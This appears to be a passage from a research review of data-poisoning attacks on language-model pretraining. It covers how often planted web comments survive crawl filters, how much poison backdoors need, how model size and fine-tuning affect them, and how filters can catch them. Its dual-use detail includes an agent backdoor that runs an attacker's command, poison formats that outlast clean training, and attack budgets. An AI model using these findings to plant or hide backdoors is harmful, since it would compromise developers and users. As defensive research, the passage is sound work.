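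Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the domain attack. They searched two datasets for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed, and found only one, whose new owner was just showing advertisements. Six datasets have since published cryptographic hashes, which let a downloader reject any image that has changed. This loses a lot of data, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. Of the 2.9 million CC-3M images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals.

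### What survives crawling and filtering

Hashes offer little help with Common Crawl, the public collection of web pages behind most open text corpora, because there is no trusted original to compare its pages with. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked how likely a comment left on a random page is to end up in training data. They inserted comments into pages from an existing crawl, without posting anything on real websites, and ran them through the filters used for Dolma 3.

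| Stage | Proportion that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% |
| The page passes basic rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the corpus, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Placing 155,000 comments would take about 115 million attempts, and placing 8.9 million would take 6.7 billion.

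An attacker may be unable to poison a fixed share of the training data. Someone who tried to post a comment on every page in the crawl would reach only 0.13% of its documents, so reaching 0.1% would mean trying about three quarters of the pages. Since a comment is usually a small part of a page, the poisoned share of tokens would be much lower.

The figure of 190,000 attempts is probably too low, though. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, whereas the documents that planted the gibberish backdoor were more than 30 times as long. If the attacker needs the same 420,000 poisoned tokens, they would need about 8,400 comments, which would take over 6 million attempts. Only 23% of the pages with comments also allowed posting without an account. If only those pages are counted, 250 comments would take about 820,000 attempts, and some of those pages may block automated posting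 in ways that the crawl doesn't reveal. But an attacker who picked pages likely to pass the filters would need fewer attempts.

Some ways of placing text on other people's pages don't get it into the crawled data. Graf and colleagues also examined more than a million advertising slots and found no text advertisements in the crawled pages. Browsers load advertisements after the page itself, usually in separate frames, so a crawler that collects the page's text misses them.

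Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes some poisons far more often than others. Claims that one company is better than another survived rewriting in 65.3% of documents, but strings of random characters survived in only 1.2%. If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, an attacker would need about 21,000 gibberish documents for 250 to survive. Gibberish poison, which needs few documents to work in laboratory experiments, is therefore among the easiest to remove by accident.

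### Do larger models need less poison?

Developers usually enlarge the model and its training data together, so researchers have to hold the data fixed to measure the effect of model size alone.

Zhang and colleagues trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then fine-tuned each into a chatbot using good answers and human preferences. Size made a clear difference to only one of the four attacks they tried, a backdoor that makes the model repeat its confidential instructions. When the backdoor was triggered, the smallest model leaked slightly less than an unpoisoned model did when given an ordinary trick prompt, and the larger models leaked more.

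A backdoor that made the models output gibberish still worked on up to 100% of prompts after the chatbot training. False or biased comparisons between products also survived the training, but a backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers did not. Its trigger often made the models incoherent, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may not have been capable enough to learn the intended behaviour.

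They also tried the gibberish attack with smaller budgets, and it clearly survived at 0.001%, or a million poisoned tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or 100,000. In the runs by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents (168,000 tokens) failed and 250 (420,000 tokens) succeeded. Two studies with different recipes and tests thus put the minimum for a gibberish backdoor between 100,000 and a million tokens.

Fine-tuning experiments show a more general effect of model size. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0 to 100 were poisoned. At each poisoning budget, all the models were therefore trained on the same number and the same share of poisoned examples.

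Larger models learned more of the unwanted behaviour. For poison that taught models to answer harmful requests, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of about 0.15 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 (assuming the regression uses natural logarithms). The effect was smaller for poison that taught a political bias. For the one backdoor tested, which made models write insecure code once the year changed, larger models also tended to learn more, but this could have been due to chance.

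In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger models were less vulnerable to the first two kinds of poison. The smallest Gemma 2 model was more vulnerable than other models of similar size, which may explain the pattern better than unusual robustness in the larger ones. Bowen and colleagues can't tell whether large models learn more from each poisoned example or lose their safety training more easily. The smallest nonzero share of poisoned data they tested was 0.5%, thousands of times the share that 250 documents make up in pretraining.

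Graf and colleagues found a case where size worked against the attacker. They pretrained models on about 40 tokens per parameter, including poison that praised one company over a rival, and measured how often each model preferred statements favouring that company. The percentages they report make it possible to compare models that saw almost the same amount of poison at very different shares. The last two columns give the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points:

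| Model | Poison share | Poisoned tokens | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709M | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 65M | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709M | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |

After pretraining, the amount of poison predicts the effect well, even though its share of the training data differs tenfold. This is notable because the attack has no rare trigger and the web contains plenty of other text about these companies. The larger model may have learned more from each token, which would hide some of the effect of dilution.

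After clean fine-tuning, the larger model kept much less of the bias, including when poison made up the same share of the training data. At a share of 0.1%, the increase in bias fell to 7.4 points in the 65M model and 2.6 points in the 1.3B model, although the larger model was trained on 20 times as much poison. Each score comes from only 60 test questions, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the decline with size is larger than that.

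### A backdoor that runs commands

The strongest evidence that larger models are more vulnerable comes from the AI agents that Hu and colleagues built, with a backdoor that runs an attacker's command when a certain kind of file path appears. All three sizes had the same poison budget, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, and the same clean training afterwards. The table gives averages over three training runs:

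| Model | Success at least once in 32 attempts | Range over the three runs | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |

The ranges for the two smaller models overlap, but every 4B run did better than every smaller one. The data did not change, so the difference must come from model size. Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works makes sense for an attacker who can wait for many users to set off the trigger. A single request is much less likely to succeed.

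The backdoor would be hard to notice. The poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on standard tests of ability, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After their clean training, they never wrote the attacker's command in a separate test with ordinary requests. The trigger also worked equally well with file paths that had not appeared in the poison.

How the attacker wrote the poison mattered at least as much as the size of the model. The results above come from documents that described the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose. When the poison consisted of sample conversations in which an assistant ran the command, the attack's success rate on the 4B model fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a learned pattern of response but doesn't correct a false belief. When the trigger was a rare string of characters instead of the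 file path, even the prose documents succeeded only 10.5% of the time. The budget was the same in all of these experiments, so no one could have predicted the outcome from it, whether measured as a share or a count.

With less poison, the results are weak and erratic. Hu and colleagues trained some models on smaller corpora, scaled to model size. In all five runs with 250 poisoned documents, the finished agent never ran the command. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, success was 0.6% for the 0.6B model, 20.8% for the 1.7B and 0.8% for the 4B. The 1.7B model reached at most 9.4% in three other runs with about ten times as much poison. Each figure for 250 or 50,000 documents comes from one run, so these results can't show how the number of poisoned documents needed changes with model size or the amount of clean data.

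The failure with 250 documents doesn't contradict the gibberish result either, because these documents were only about 200 tokens long, or about 50,000 tokens in total. That is an eighth of the amount that produced gibberish. The run with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, is a fairer comparison, and there the 4B agent's success rate was 1.4%. The agent therefore rarely showed the more complicated behaviour after further training, even with an amount of poison that reliably taught models to produce gibberish.

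### Beyond the sizes that researchers have tested

Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their 4B model, but they could not afford to test this. The largest model in the 250-document experiments had 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 58 times as large, and a small effect of dilution could add up over that distance. In the formula m* ∝ nᵇ, which relates the number of poisoned documents needed to the amount of clean data, 250 documents would become:

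| Exponent b | Documents needed for 15 trillion tokens | Comments the attacker would have to attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the count matters) | 250 | 190,000 |
| 0.2 | 560 | 420,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,900 | 1.4 million |
| 1 (only the share matters) | 14,400 | 10.8 million |

The last column uses the 0.13% inclusion rate and treats each comment as a full document, so it is a low estimate. Still, a simple backdoor is dangerous even if the count isn't exactly constant. With b at 0.5, an attacker would need less than a thousandth of the 8.9 million documents in a 0.1% share.

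It is less clear whether the backdoor would still work in the finished product. Souly and colleagues did not test whether theirs survived the training that turns a model into a chatbot. In the other studies, the gibberish backdoor survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but the backdoor for harmful answers disappeared and the company bias faded faster in larger models. Those chatbots were also trained on only about 5% of the data in OLMo's full pretraining. Commercial developers often finish pretraining with higher-quality text, and nobody has published a test of how that affects an agent backdoor.

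All of these backdoors also had simple targets, such as random text or one fixed command. A more worrying backdoor might make a coding agent add a different, subtle flaw to each program it works on. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could produce such behaviour as durably.

### What a filter has to catch

Suppose an attacker poisons 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, and the developer's filter removes 99% of the poison. The poisoned share falls to 0.001%, but about 89,000 poisoned documents remain, more than 350 times the number used to plant the gibberish backdoor. To leave fewer than 250, the filter would have to remove about 99.997% of the poisoned documents.

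This is why Hu and colleagues think a filter needs to find nearly every poisoned document. The filter can miss a larger share if the attacker can't place many. Against 1,000 documents, catching slightly more than 75% is enough, and against 300, even a poor filter may bring the number below the minimum. Filtering therefore works best with measures that make poison harder to place. For example, Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia hold each snapshot for a day so that editors can correct it. They estimate that this would catch 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute hold. An attacker would then have to make 2,500 malicious edits to keep 250, which would be more likely to attract attention.

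The filters that Graf and colleagues tested rejected 94.5% of the pages with a planted comment. These filters screen for poor writing and unwanted languages rather than poison, and they also rejected 92.8% of pages with ordinary comments. An attacker would have to try about 18 times as many pages, but the attack would still be possible. Developers could remove comment sections before training, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare copies of a page from different dates to find text that strangers have added.

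Reviewing suspicious documents by hand isn't practical at this scale. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains about 8.9 billion documents of 1,680 tokens each. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents would flag 89 million of them, so even if it caught all 250 poisoned ones, only about one flagged document in 360,000 would be poisoned. The developer could instead delete everything the filter flags, which would remove about 1% of the corpus.

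The defender does have the advantage of acting second. As Souly and colleagues note, the attacker has to choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. A backdoor needs many documents that teach the same thing, so finding one may lead to the others. This is easiest when the trigger is a strange string, and much harder when it is an ordinary file path in documents that differ in topic and style, as in the agent experiments. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which works even if the defender doesn't know the trigger or how much poison got through.

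### How studies should report the budget

Neither a percentage nor a document count is enough on its own, because a percentage omits how many pages an attacker must write and a document count omits their length. The run with 2,500 documents used ten times as many documents as the 250-document experiments, but only 1.2 times as many tokens. Its budget was about three times that of the 13B model as a share of the training tokens. The apparent gap in difficulty between the two backdoors therefore depends on which ratio is used. Readers can work out all three if a study gives the number of poisoned documents, their average length and the size of the corpus in tokens.

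Which of these figures is most useful depends on how the attacker adds text to the training data. Someone who posts comments or edits articles has to place each one separately, so the number of documents best reflects the effort involved. Someone who owns a website can make a page as long as they like, so the number of tokens may be more useful. For false claims about an existing subject, a study should also estimate how much clean text the corpus has on that subject, since this can matter more than the size of the whole corpus.

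Researchers also need to specify what counts as success and when they measured it. Attacks on the same 4B agent succeed 92.7% of the time when the attacker gets 32 attempts and 50.9% when the attacker gets one. The company bias in the 709M model was 11.1 points after pretraining and 1.5 points after fine-tuning. Single runs are a poor basis for estimating a minimum budget, because success rates ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs of the 1.7B agent with identical budgets.

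Souly and colleagues recommend analysing poisoning by the absolute number of samples instead of the percentage. Their experiments support this for backdoors with rare triggers. But a researcher studying general damage to a model still needs the percentage, so it would be a mistake to stop reporting the size of the clean data.
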